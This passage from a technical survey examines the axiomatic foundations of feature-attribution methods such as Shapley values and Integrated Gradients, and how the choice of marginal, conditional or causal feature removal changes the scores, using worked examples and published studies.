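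Any other fixed order would also satisfy the three properties, and so would a weighted average of the attributions from different orders, if the weights are the same for every model. Infinitely many methods therefore satisfy them. For x₁·x₂² at (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, the properties allow every split from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

The original proof fails at a step that swaps two features, because the swap is valid only if the method already treats them alike. Two smaller faults involve features absent from the input. Lundberg and Lee stated symmetry for all features, including absent ones, so a present feature could be interchangeable with an absent one. Since the absent feature must score zero, the present one would too, and the scores could not account for the output. Their formula also counted absent features when it weighted the subsets. If one of three features is absent, and the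 output is 1 for either present feature alone and 2 for both, the formula gives the present features 1/2 each, so the scores sum to 1 instead of 2.

The repaired theorem restores symmetry as a requirement, applies symmetry and consistency only to features that are present, and corrects the formula. Shapley values are then the only scores that meet all the requirements. The repair does little to weaken the case for Shapley values, since most people who accept the other properties will accept symmetry too. But it does mean that Lundberg and Lee were wrong to conclude that every other additive method must lack local accuracy or consistency.

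### A theorem about costs, applied to models

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only path methods satisfy four axioms (completeness, linearity, the null-feature axiom and implementation invariance). They then argued that symmetry narrows the choice to the straight-line path, but both arguments had gaps.

The first step came from Friedman's theorem about dividing a shared cost. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that the theorem assumes the cost never falls when someone demands more and nobody's share is negative. Models don't work this way. For example, a higher income usually lowers an estimated risk, so some scores have to be negative. But a method that can give negative scores can also use a path that doubles back.

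One such path for x₁·x₂² starts at (0, 0), goes around the square through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then goes through (1, 0) to end at (1, 1). The score for x₁ drops by 1 when x₁ falls from 1 to 0 while x₂ is 1, and the other moves in x₁ don't change the output. The score for x₂ rises by 1 each time x₂ rises while x₁ is 1, which happens twice. The scores are therefore (−1, 2). They sum to 1, and the method satisfies all four axioms, but x₁ gets a negative score. An average of paths that only move forwards could not give this result, because raising x₁ never lowers the output.

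Lundstrom and colleagues exclude such methods with a further axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which says that no score may be negative if moving any feature from its baseline value towards its input value never lowers the output. They prove that, for smooth models, the methods satisfying this axiom, completeness, linearity and the null-feature axiom are exactly the forward-moving path methods and their weighted averages. The proof adds to the model a linear function steep enough that the sum never falls as features move towards their input values, then applies Friedman's theorem to the sum. The axioms fix the scores of the linear function, so subtracting them leaves the scores of the model. The theorem extends to ReLU networks if the paths do not run along the kinks. Adding the same axiom also repairs two other published uniqueness claims that relied on results about cost sharing.

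The new axiom is easy to accept for inputs, but less so for internal components. Conductance, a common way to score a hidden neuron, follows the neuron's activation as the input moves in a straight line from the baseline. The activation may rise and then fall, so its path can double back. Lundstrom and colleagues take this as a sign that such paths are useful. They leave open whether every method that satisfies the original four axioms is at least an average over paths, including those that double back.

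### From many paths to the straight line

The second step fails because symmetry applies only to features with equal input values and equal baseline values. Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas pointed out in 2021 that a method can use the straight-line path in those cases and a different path in others. For example, it could take the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), but raise x₁ fully before x₂ on the way from (0, 0) to (1, 3).

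Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close this gap by also requiring that a change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, leave the scores unchanged. The path to (1, 3) must then be a stretched copy of the path to (1, 1), so it is straight too. But this result covers only single-path methods. Shapley values average over many paths, and they also preserve symmetry and are unaffected by changes of units. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify using one path on the grounds that it takes less computation, which is a good practical reason but doesn't show that the scores measure importance.

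Other theorems single out Integrated Gradients among all baseline methods by adding an axiom that Shapley values violate. One such axiom, proportionality, applies to models whose output depends only on the sum of the features. It requires each feature's score to be proportional to its value when the baseline is all zeros. For min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 3), the scores must therefore be 1/4 and 3/4, but the Shapley values are 1/2 each. The axiom suits cases where investors put different amounts of money into one fund, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it seems less natural for models.

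Another condition is symmetric monotonicity. If one feature's slope in one model is no greater than another feature's slope in a second model everywhere between the baseline and the input, the first feature's score per unit of change must be no greater than the second's. This condition also goes back to Young and closely resembles the one he used for Shapley values. Both express the idea that a feature's share should depend only on what it adds. That idea leads to Shapley values if "adds" means the change in output when the whole feature appears, and to Integrated Gradients if it means the slope.

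Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is a single best method, since economists have proved that no rule for sharing costs has every desirable property. They treat the additional axioms as describing when Integrated Gradients is suitable.

### What the methods disagree about

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, show exactly where the choice lies. For a given baseline, every model is a sum of pure interactions in exactly one way. A pure interaction among a set of features depends on all of them and on nothing else, and it is zero whenever any of them is at its baseline value. To find the part p_S that belongs to a set S, take the output with only S present and subtract the parts that belong to smaller sets:

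p_S(x) = f(x_S) − Σ p_T(x), summed over every T smaller than and contained in S

In the model a + b·x₁² + c·sin x₂ + d·x₁x₂², with a baseline of zeros, the constant a belongs to the empty set, b·x₁² to the first feature, c·sin x₂ to the second and d·x₁x₂² to the pair.

When a model is written as a sum of parts, the null-feature axiom means that only the features in a part receive shares of it. Completeness makes those shares sum to the whole part, and linearity makes a feature's score the sum of its shares. A part with one feature therefore goes entirely to that feature, and the method is determined by how it divides the parts with two or more. Shapley values are the only linear method that divides every such part equally among its features. Integrated Gradients is the only linear method that divides products of powers in proportion to their exponents and whose scores for a smooth model are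 the limit of its scores for the model's Taylor approximations.

The decomposition does not favour either rule, and it also depends on the baseline. With a baseline of (1, 0), the model x₁·x₂² splits into x₂² for the second feature and (x₁ − 1)·x₂² for the pair. The pair's part is zero at (1, 1), which leaves nothing to divide between the features.

Another option is to report the joint effects without dividing them. Here are the parts, at (1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, for three models that all have Shapley values of (1/2, 1/2):

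| Model | x₁ alone | x₂ alone | The pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁·x₂² | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| min(1, x₁ + x₂) | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The parts distinguish all three models, but a model with n features has 2ⁿ − 1 parts. Most interaction methods therefore stop at pairs or triples, so they too need a rule for dividing the effects of larger groups. They also differ in how much they attribute to pairs. For x₁·x₂², Integrated Hessians, an extension of Integrated Gradients, gives the pair only 4/9. It gives 1/9 to the first feature and 4/9 to the second, although neither feature changes the output alone. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose a correction that gives the pair the full value of 1.

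### Fourteen methods as sharing rules

*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* extends this approach to methods that have nothing to do with game theory. It expands the model as a Taylor series around the baseline and sorts the terms. The terms that involve only feature j add up to its independent effect, φ(j), and the terms that involve exactly the features in a set S add up to their interaction effect, I(S):

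f(x) = f(x′) + Σⱼ φ(j) + Σ_S I(S)

Each of the fourteen methods then gives feature i a weighted sum of these effects:

Aᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢ,ⱼ · φ(j) + Σ_S wᵢ,S · I(S)

The methods differ only in their weights. For an interaction among three features, each feature's weight is 1 under occlusion and 1/3 under Shapley values. Some rules look odd in this form, such as the LRP rule that weights positive and negative contributions by α and β. Under this rule, an input that contributes positively to a neuron gets α times its own independent effect (double when α is 2), plus a share of effects that involve only the negative inputs.

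The framework leads to three tests of whether a method accounts for every effect, assigns each effect only to the features involved in it, and gives those features shares that add up to the full effect. Deng and colleagues list six methods that pass: Shapley values and a version adapted for deep networks, Integrated Gradients and a version adapted for many baselines, and two forms of DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from the baseline through a network. The eight that fail include occlusion, gradient times input, Deep Taylor Decomposition and the LRP rules.

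The tests are useful for finding methods that lose or misplace part of the output. But someone who wants causal effects can reject the third test, because occlusion fails it by crediting each necessary feature with the full effect. The tests also don't determine which passing method to use, because they only apply completeness and the null-feature axiom to each effect separately. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both pass, but Shapley values divide the rise in x₁·x₂² equally between the two features, while Integrated Gradients gives x₂ two thirds.

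### What every method must share

Taimeskhanov and Garreau ask what all methods that satisfy completeness, linearity and the null-feature axiom have in common. They pick any point x₀ and write a smooth model as its linear approximation there plus a remainder R. The axioms determine the scores of the linear part, so every such method must give

Aᵢ(x, f) = ∂f/∂xᵢ(x₀) · (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) + Aᵢ(x, R)

If x₀ is the input itself, the first term is gradient times input. For features that range from 0 to 1, the theorem limits the size of the rest:

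‖A(x, R)‖ ≤ L·n·M/2

Here n is the number of features, and M is the model's greatest curvature, measured by its second derivatives. L is the most the scores can change per unit change in the model's outputs. For a linear model, M is zero and every method gives gradient times input.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau see this as a weakness of the axioms. They suggest that known faults of gradient times input, such as a tendency to act like an edge detector, may carry over to every method that satisfies the axioms. But the bound is too loose to show this for strongly curved models. For x₁·x₂², M is about 3.24 and L is 2 for Shapley values, so the bound allows scores about 6.5 away from the gradient-times-input scores of (1, 2), even though the output changes by only 1. Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose to cover ReLU networks by smoothing the kinks, but M grows without limit as the smoothed network approaches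 the original.

Integrated Gradients doesn't even meet the condition that L be finite. Adding the ripple ε·sin(k(x₁ − x₂)) to a model changes its output by at most ε. At (1, 1), however, it changes the two scores by εk and −εk, and k can be as large as one likes. (Integrated Gradients does stay close to gradient times input when the curvature is low, but for a different reason: the slopes then change little along the line.)

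The theorem therefore supports the weaker conclusion that all methods that satisfy the axioms agree about linear models, but can disagree more as models become more nonlinear.

### Scores built from rectangles

Taimeskhanov and Garreau's alternative keeps only linearity and starts from a simple model. With two features between 0 and 1, the model outputs 1 if x₁ is between a and b and x₂ is between c and d, and 0 otherwise. If x₁ is in its interval, the first feature scores d − c, the length of the other interval. If x₂ is in its interval, the second feature scores b − a. They reason that when the interval for x₂ covers most of its range, almost any value of x₂ falls inside it, so the condition on x₁ matters more.

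A fine grid of such rectangles can approximate any continuous model, and linearity adds up the scores. As the rectangles shrink, the scores approach

A₁ = ∫₀¹ f(x₁, y) dy and A₂ = ∫₀¹ f(y, x₂) dy

Each score is the average output with one feature held at its actual value while the other varies evenly over its range. For x₁·x₂² at (1, 1), the scores are (1/3, 1/2), which are also the average causal effects against a baseline of zeros.

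Different scores for the rectangles lead to different methods. Taimeskhanov and Garreau use a classical theorem to show that if a method is linear and its scores vary continuously with the model's outputs, each score is a weighted sum of those outputs over the input space. Choosing a method then means choosing the weights for each feature. Integrated Gradients falls outside this framework because an arbitrarily small ripple in the model's outputs can change its scores a great deal.

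Without the null-feature axiom, a method can give a nonzero score to a feature the model never uses. For the model 3x₁, the rectangle method gives x₂ a score of 3/2, the model's average output. Subtracting the average output would fix this, but the reason for subtracting it is the null-feature axiom, which the construction was meant to avoid.

The rule for rectangles also needs justification, because measuring importance by the length of an interval assumes that all values are equally likely. Taimeskhanov and Garreau look for weights that maximise recall, the proportion of a linear model's used features that score above a threshold. Many different weights maximise recall, and it doesn't penalise a method for giving high scores to unused features.

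### Giving up symmetry, linearity or completeness

*Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) recommends keeping completeness, because it ties the scores to the quantity the user wants to explain, and treating the other axioms as optional. It describes two families of methods that satisfy completeness. Methods in the Weber set add the features in a random order, with any fixed probabilities for the orders. The counterexample to Lundberg and Lee's claim is the case where one order has all the probability. Methods in the Harsanyi set divide each pure interaction among its features in any fixed proportions. Shapley values belong to both sets, with equally likely orders in the first and equal shares in the second.

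Knowledge about the features can be a reason to give up symmetry. If age can influence income but not the reverse, a user might allow only orders in which age comes before income. Christopher Frye and colleagues proposed using causal knowledge this way in 2020. But a fixed order can give one feature all the credit for an interaction. If x₁ always joins first, x₂ gets the whole rise in x₁·x₂², although neither feature has any effect without the other.

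Il Idrissi and colleagues also give an example where a non-linear rule helps. The model is x₁ + x₂, and a third feature, which the model ignores, is correlated with x₁. The aim is to divide up the variance of the output over all inputs, not to explain one prediction. With a correlation of 0.9, the Shapley values are about 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20, so the unused feature gets a fifth of the total. A rule based on proportional shares gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which is better for finding unused features. But the problem comes from the value function, which credits the third feature for the information it carries about x₁. Il Idrissi and colleagues stress that the axioms govern only how to combine the values v(S), and that no way of combining them can correct a badly chosen value function.

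The best-known alternative that doesn't satisfy completeness is the Banzhaf value, which averages what a feature adds to each set of other features, weighting all sets equally. Deng and colleagues note that it is the only method to satisfy linearity, symmetry, the null-feature axiom and 2-efficiency, which requires that when two features are merged into one, the merged feature's score equals the sum of their separate scores.

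Shapley values lack this property. For x₁·x₂·x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, each feature gets 1/3. If the first two are merged, two features remain and each gets 1/2, so merging lowers the pair's total from 2/3 to 1/2. The Banzhaf values are 1/4 each, and the pair's total is 1/2 before and after merging. Keeping the total unchanged is an advantage when the division into features is arbitrary, as it is for patches of an image. But the Banzhaf values here sum to 3/4, although the output is 1, and for a product of ten features they sum to only about 0.02.

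According to Sarpong and Commey, asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct usually means asking which axioms one prefers. A user's purpose can often be a better reason to choose an axiom than preference. An insurer that itemises a premium needs completeness, but someone who only wants to rank patches of an image doesn't, and may care more that the scores don't depend on how the image was divided.

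### Agreement between frameworks

Agreement between different theories might settle the choice if the axioms don't. Deng and colleagues count it in a method's favour if it fits many of their seven frameworks. Integrated Gradients fits four, and Shapley values fit five. Such agreement would be strong evidence if the frameworks had independent assumptions and could have led to different scores.

Shapley values can be described in five ways: as an additive approximation, a weighted average of contributions, an average over paths, a summary of what happens when features are removed, and a way of sharing Taylor effects among features. With a fixed baseline, all five give the same formula, a linear combination of the model's 2ⁿ outputs, one for each set of present features. Integrated Gradients is not an independent check on Shapley values either, because its formula extends theirs.

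Most of the frameworks also admit many methods. Fourteen fit the Taylor framework, and 26 fit the one based on removing features. A framework that fits both occlusion's scores of (1, 1) and the Shapley values of (1/2, 1/2) gives no reason to prefer either. The number of frameworks a method fits also depends on which ones researchers happen to have written down. Taimeskhanov and Garreau's framework would add one to the total for Shapley values but none for Integrated Gradients.

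One could make a similar case for a rival. The average causal effect, LIME with many thin bins, and the rectangle construction with the average output subtracted all give scores of (1/6, 1/3) for x₁·x₂². But all three assume that the features vary independently and evenly over their ranges.

The most impressive agreement between Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, on the product x₁·x₂, follows from two axioms that both methods satisfy, completeness and symmetry. At (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, these axioms require an equal split. Both methods therefore give each feature one half, even though Shapley values use only the outputs at the four corners of the square and Integrated Gradients uses only the slopes along its diagonal. The two methods disagree on x₁·x₂², where the functional version of symmetry no longer applies.

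## What does it mean to remove a feature?

Shapley values and occlusion both need a value function v(S), which must specify what replaces the features outside S. The Shapley axioms don't determine this replacement, since they govern only how to combine the values of v. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) points out that many methods based on the same uniqueness theorem give very different scores because they replace absent features differently.

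The choice of how to fill in absent features can change a score's sign. In one of their examples, the model is 100x₁ + x₂ and the records (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally common. At the input (1, 1), x₂ scores 1/3 if we fill in absent features from the whole dataset, but about −7.9 if we use only the records that match the features we know. The second score is negative because x₁ is 1 in two thirds of all records but in only half of those where x₂ is 1, so learning that x₂ is 1 lowers the expected output. At (1, 0), using only matching records gives x₂ a score of about 16.1, so the score falls by 24 when x₂ rises from 0 to 1, even though the model's output rises by 1.

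### Four ways to fill the gaps

Let x_S be the input's values for the features in S, and let R be the remaining features. X_S and X_R are the values of the same features in a randomly chosen record. The four common rules are:

- **Fixed baseline:** v(S) = f(x_S, x′_R)
- **Marginal:** v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]
- **Conditional:** v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ]
- **Causal:** v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

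Suppose a bank's model uses education and income, and we remove the income of an applicant with a degree. A fixed baseline replaces it with the income of one reference applicant. Marginal removal averages the model's output over the incomes of all applicants, and conditional removal averages it over the incomes of applicants with degrees. Causal removal uses the incomes people would have if they were all given degrees. The causal and conditional results can differ because people with rich parents may be more likely to have both a degree and a high income.

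Marginal and conditional removal agree if the features are independent, which they rarely are. Sarpong and Commey call the value function "often the most consequential modelling choice" in Shapley-based attribution. Marginal removal also has two versions. In the formula above, the absent features all come from the same record, which preserves the dependence between them. Some methods instead draw each feature separately. If the model is x₁·x₂ and the two features are equally likely to be both 0 or both 1, the average output is 1/2 in the first version and 1/4 in the second, so the scores add up to different totals.

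Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a fixed baseline and call the resulting method Baseline Shapley. They state their axioms as properties of the model f instead of v. Besides completeness, linearity, symmetry and the null-feature axiom, they require that a change of units leave the scores unchanged. If raising a feature never lowers the output, they also require that raising it never lower the feature's score. They argue that only Baseline Shapley satisfies all these axioms. But their theorem considers only methods that compare the input with a single baseline, so it doesn't justify preferring a baseline to a distribution of data.

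A better argument for a fixed baseline is that the user can choose it to suit the question. If a rejected applicant wants to know what to change, the bank can pick a baseline with the same age as the applicant. Age then scores zero, and the explanation covers only things the applicant can change. When no baseline is an obvious choice, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest averaging over baselines drawn at random. This is the same as marginal removal if the baselines are drawn from the data.

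### Credit for a feature that the model ignores

Janzing and colleagues use a small example to argue against conditional removal. Two binary features, x₁ and x₂, are always equal, and each value occurs half the time. The model is f = x₁, so its output does not depend on x₂. At the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, which leaves a difference of 1/2 to divide between the two features.

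| Features present | v, marginal | v, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1/2 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The rules differ only in the third row. If we know that x₂ is 1, conditional removal infers that x₁ is 1 too, whereas marginal removal leaves x₁ at 0 half the time. With conditional removal, the Shapley values are

φ₁ = ½·(1 − 1/2) + ½·(1 − 1) = 1/4  
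φ₂ = ½·(1 − 1/2) + ½·(1 − 1) = 1/4

With marginal removal, they are

φ₁ = ½·(1 − 1/2) + ½·(1 − 1/2) = 1/2  
φ₂ = ½·(1/2 − 1/2) + ½·(1 − 1) = 0

Suppose a model uses only the first of two features, and each feature's value can be inferred from the other. With conditional removal, Shapley values give half the credit to the feature that the model ignores. Occlusion scores are (1/2, 0) with marginal removal but (0, 0) with conditional removal, because the removed feature's value can still be inferred from the one that remains.

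Janzing and colleagues explain that Shapley values satisfy the null-feature axiom only for the game v. Adding x₂ to the empty set changes v from 1/2 to 1, so x₂ can receive credit without violating the axiom, even though the model ignores it.

This also happens with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional removal gave the other seven non-zero scores. They worry that such scores could lead a fairness auditor to conclude that a model uses a forbidden feature when it doesn't.

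### Scores that depend on impossible inputs

Now change the model to

g = x₁ + c·(x₁ − x₂)

where c is any number. The two features are always equal, so the added term is always zero, and g gives the same output as f on every input that ever occurs. No test on real data could distinguish the two models. The conditional scores are still (1/4, 1/4), because conditional removal only ever runs the model on (0, 0) and (1, 1).

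Marginal removal also runs it on (1, 0) and (0, 1). With only x₁ present, the average output is 1 + c/2. With only x₂ present, it is 1/2 − c/2. The scores are therefore

φ₁ = 1/2 + c/2  
φ₂ = −c/2

| c | Model g | Marginal scores | Conditional scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x₁ | (1/2, 0) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| −1/2 | (x₁ + x₂)/2 | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| −1 | x₂ | (0, 1/2) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| 10 | 11x₁ − 10x₂ | (5.5, −5) | (1/4, 1/4) |

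The marginal scores can have any size and either sign, depending on how the model behaves on inputs that never occur. A fixed baseline of (0, 0) has the same weakness and gives scores of (1 + c, −c).

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues point out in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) that if features obey an exact relationship in the data, adding a multiple of it to the model doesn't change predictions on real data. For example, if x₁ − x₂ = 0 for every real record, any multiple of x₁ − x₂ can be added. To test the practical consequence, they trained a network on census records to predict whether a person earned over $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data, but its marginal score for sex, averaged over the dataset, was zero, so a company could use this method to make a biased model look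 fair. The conditional scores were similar for both networks.

### Why the program's inputs are the right thing to change

Janzing and colleagues want to explain the algorithm, so they intervene on the numbers fed to the program, not on a person's real features. Because the other inputs keep their joint distribution, this intervention is the same as marginal removal:

E[ f | do(inputs in S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

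Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP scores with conditional removal, but to make the calculation feasible they treated the features as independent, which amounts to marginal removal. Other researchers tried to improve this approximation. Janzing and colleagues think that marginal removal is the correct definition, and that a more accurate estimate of the conditional values would therefore make the scores worse. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) lists KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP, SHAP's version for tree models, among the algorithms that use marginal removal in practice.

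Rozenfeld (2024) argues in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* that, for two features, the conditional scores are the average of the scores under two causal assumptions. Under the first, x₁ determines x₂ and gets credit for its influence. Under the second, the roles are reversed. In the example with f = x₁, these assumptions give (1/2, 0) and (0, 1/2), which average to (1/4, 1/4). Rozenfeld concludes that conditional removal treats correlation as causation and is therefore unsound.

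The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion follows only if we read the scores as causal effects. "Knowing x₂ tells you the output" is true in this example, but it isn't a causal claim. Rozenfeld also concedes that marginal removal can require impossible inputs, such as a child under 16 with a driving licence, but regards this as a practical problem that better handling of the model's extrapolation could reduce. That is too optimistic for g, which has no correct extrapolation to (1, 0) because the data contain nothing to extrapolate from.

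### Why the inputs should be realistic

Frye and colleagues object that a model's output on an impossible input is meaningless. Training shapes a network's behaviour only where there are data, and networks often behave erratically elsewhere. Even someone who wants to know how the model works learns little from averaging its output over impossible inputs.

They support this with a test where the right answer is known. Each record had 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden value that was either 0 or 1. In 1% of records, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. They trained a standard outlier detector, which classified every record correctly, and counted an explanation as wrong if those five features didn't get the five highest scores. With marginal removal, a quarter of the explanations were wrong when there was very little noise, and two thirds at the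 highest noise level. Conditional removal made far fewer mistakes. Marginal removal did worse because combining features from two normal records often produces a mixture of zeros and ones, which the detector correctly flags as an outlier, so the real outliers were being compared with artificial ones.

This is strong evidence about outlier detectors, whose purpose is to detect unusual combinations, but weaker evidence about models that respond sensibly to a wider range of inputs.

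In another test, they trained a random forest, an average of many decision trees, to predict LSD use from ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs. They also trained a separate forest on every subset of the answers (1,024 in all) and measured how much accuracy each answer added. The results closely matched the conditional scores of the original forest. Frye and colleagues explain this match by showing that if a model's probabilities are exactly right, v(S) under conditional removal is the true probability of the outcome given the features in S. The scores then describe how informative each feature is, and any other perfect model would get the same scores. This is a reason to trust the scores as a description of the data, but it also means they can't show how one accurate model differs from another.

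In *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) see merit in both positions. They show that changing a model where data are scarce can distort even accurately computed conditional scores, so conditional removal isn't a complete defence against manipulation. They propose axioms for the value function itself and prove that only one function satisfies them, one that depends on both the model's output at an input and how probable that input is. The resulting scores resist this kind of manipulation, but they no longer satisfy the original axioms as properties of the model.

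### Using a known causal graph

Marginal removal ignores the relationships among features, while conditional removal uses them but ignores their causal direction. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) accounts for both by applying the do-operator, which sets a variable by intervention, to the real features instead of the program's inputs. For example, setting the season then changes the temperature, but setting the temperature doesn't change the season.

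"Causal Shapley Values" compares four explanations for a correlation between two features: x₁ causes x₂, x₂ causes x₁, a third factor causes both, or each influences the other. The model uses only x₂. Marginal removal therefore never gives x₁ credit, while conditional removal gives x₁ the same nonzero credit in all four cases. Causal removal gives x₁ credit only in the first and last cases, where x₁ influences x₂. It also splits each feature's score into a direct and an indirect effect.

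Heskes and colleagues applied this to a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for 10 October 2012 and 6,241 for 3 December, both days of about 13 °C. The marginal scores were almost the same for the two days and attributed both predictions mainly to temperature, although 13 °C is cool for October and mild for December. The causal scores differed between the days and attributed the predictions to both season and temperature. This seems closer to how a person would explain the predictions, but there is no correct answer to compare it with, and Heskes and colleagues say that user studies are still needed to confirm the benefit.

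Heskes and colleagues' method doesn't need a complete causal graph. The user sorts the features into groups, puts the groups in causal order, and says whether the correlations within each group come from a common cause or from mutual influence. In the bicycle example, the order was the long-term trend, then season, then weather. The method also needs an estimate of how the features vary together, for which Heskes and colleagues assumed a multivariate normal distribution. If the user gets the order wrong, the scores will be wrong too, and the user can't detect the error from the calculation.

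Causal removal can also require running the model on impossible inputs. Suppose x₂ in the worked example is a copy of x₁. Setting x₁ to 1 makes x₂ equal 1, but setting x₂ to 1 leaves x₁ at 0 half the time, so we still have to run the model on (0, 1). The scores for g are (1/2 + c/4, −c/4), which depend on c half as much as the marginal scores do.

In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) keep conditional removal but give up symmetry, averaging only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. If x₁ must come first in the worked example, the scores are (1/2, 0) for every value of c, including c = −1, where the model depends only on x₂. The method therefore credits the source of the information instead of the input that the model uses. A user who wants the opposite can put effects before causes.

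On the census data, the asymmetric method placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small score under ordinary conditional removal but the largest score under the asymmetric method, because it helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours. The asymmetric method requires less knowledge than causal removal, since one known cause is enough to restrict the orders in which features are added. But it can't distinguish a common cause from mutual influence, so it may credit a feature for a correlation the feature didn't cause.

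Heskes and colleagues found that asymmetric scores can also change abruptly. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent fair coins lands heads. Each coin then scores 1/4 whenever the output is 1. Declaring that the first coin comes before the second changes the scores to 0 for the first and 1/2 for the second, even if the first has no influence on the second. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026), which applies asymmetric values to genetic data, states that the symmetric and asymmetric versions are identical under marginal removal. This can't be true of models with interactions, because marginal and conditional removal agree when features are independent, so the two versions differ for the coins under marginal removal too.

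A rule that one feature determines another can produce the same scores as a causal graph. *RelShap* (2026) considers a linear model, αx₁ + βx₂, where x₁ determines x₂, as a postcode might determine a city. When only x₁ is present, the method fills in x₂ with the value that x₁ determines. When only x₂ is present, the method fills in x₁ as marginal removal would. Half of the marginal score for x₂ then moves to x₁, as it would under causal removal if x₁ caused x₂.

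Explaining a real outcome has stricter requirements than explaining a model's output. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) defines v(S) as the expected outcome after an intervention on the features in S. It assumes a known causal graph, data from which all these effects can be worked out, and a non-zero probability for every combination of values. Two features that are always equal break the last condition, because a model can be run on inputs where they differ but no real outcome can be observed for them. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) makes the second condition easier to check. It proves that if the graph allows the effect of each single feature to be worked out, it allows the effects of all sets, so 20 features require 20 checks instead of about a million.

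### Estimating conditional values

Conditional removal is difficult in practice because it averages over records that match the input on every feature in S, and there may not be any. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if each of the input's values is unique in the data, the only matching record is the input itself, so v(S) equals f(x) for every non-empty S and all features get the same score, whatever the model does. Training a network to predict the output from incomplete inputs doesn't automatically help. Yeh and colleagues prove that the network with the lowest possible training error reproduces the same average over exact matches. Any useful estimate therefore needs an assumption about what the data look like between the recorded points.

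*shapr* (2025), which presents software for conditional Shapley values in R and Python, warns that marginal values can mislead when features are highly dependent. Methods for estimating conditional values either model the distribution of the data and draw the absent features from it, or treat each v(S) as a regression problem. Regression works because the conditional average of f(x) is the prediction from the features in S that minimizes expected squared error.

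Regression normally requires training a separate model for each set of features. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) avoids this with TabPFN, a network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. TabPFN takes a new dataset as part of its input and makes predictions without further training. Because the true values are unknown for real datasets, Olsen and Christensen measured how well each estimate of v(S) predicted the model's output, and TabPFN came first on three of the five they tested. On an abalone dataset with eight features, it reduced the error by about 3% and took roughly 4 minutes, compared with 12 hours for the previous best method, although it ran on faster hardware.

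The models for the other two datasets were tree-based, so their outputs change in sudden steps. Olsen and Christensen describe TabPFN as only slightly worse on these datasets. On the wine data, its errors ranged from 0.129 to 0.145, compared with 0.071 for random forests and 0.145 for assuming independence, so their description understates the problem. A good general-purpose predictor can still estimate conditional values poorly for a particular model.

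*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) adds confidence intervals to scores that measure each feature's importance over a whole dataset. In one simulation, the model was 2x₁ + x₃, and an unused feature x₂ had a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. The true importance of x₂ was 1.28 under conditional removal and 0 under marginal removal. With 500 records, x₂ was significant in all 60 trials under conditional removal and in 5% of them under marginal removal, about as often as expected by chance. The results differ because the two methods estimate different quantities, so neither is an error.

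With independent features, Gnasso's 95% intervals contained the true value 91% to 96% of the time. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, coverage fell to 73% for one and 68% for the other, and more data didn't fix this. The intervals are therefore least reliable when features are strongly correlated, which is also when the choice between marginal and conditional removal matters most. Gnasso recommends scoring such features as a group.

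### Do the two sides disagree?

Much of the dispute disappears once each side states what it is trying to measure. Marginal removal measures how the program responds when someone sets its inputs, while conditional removal measures how much a feature's value reveals about the output. In the example with f = x₁, x₂ has no effect on the program, yet anyone who knows x₂ can predict the output perfectly.

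*True to the Model or True to the Data?* supports this with two experiments. Marginal scores did better in the loan experiment. The second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. The researchers fitted a lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal scores, because conditional scores also credited genes that the model had ignored.

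However, they got similar results by applying marginal removal to an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features. Fitting it took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. In the worked example, spreading the weights equally, as in the model (x₁ + x₂)/2, gives marginal scores of (1/4, 1/4), the same as the conditional ones. Scientists who are free to choose their model may therefore not need conditional removal.

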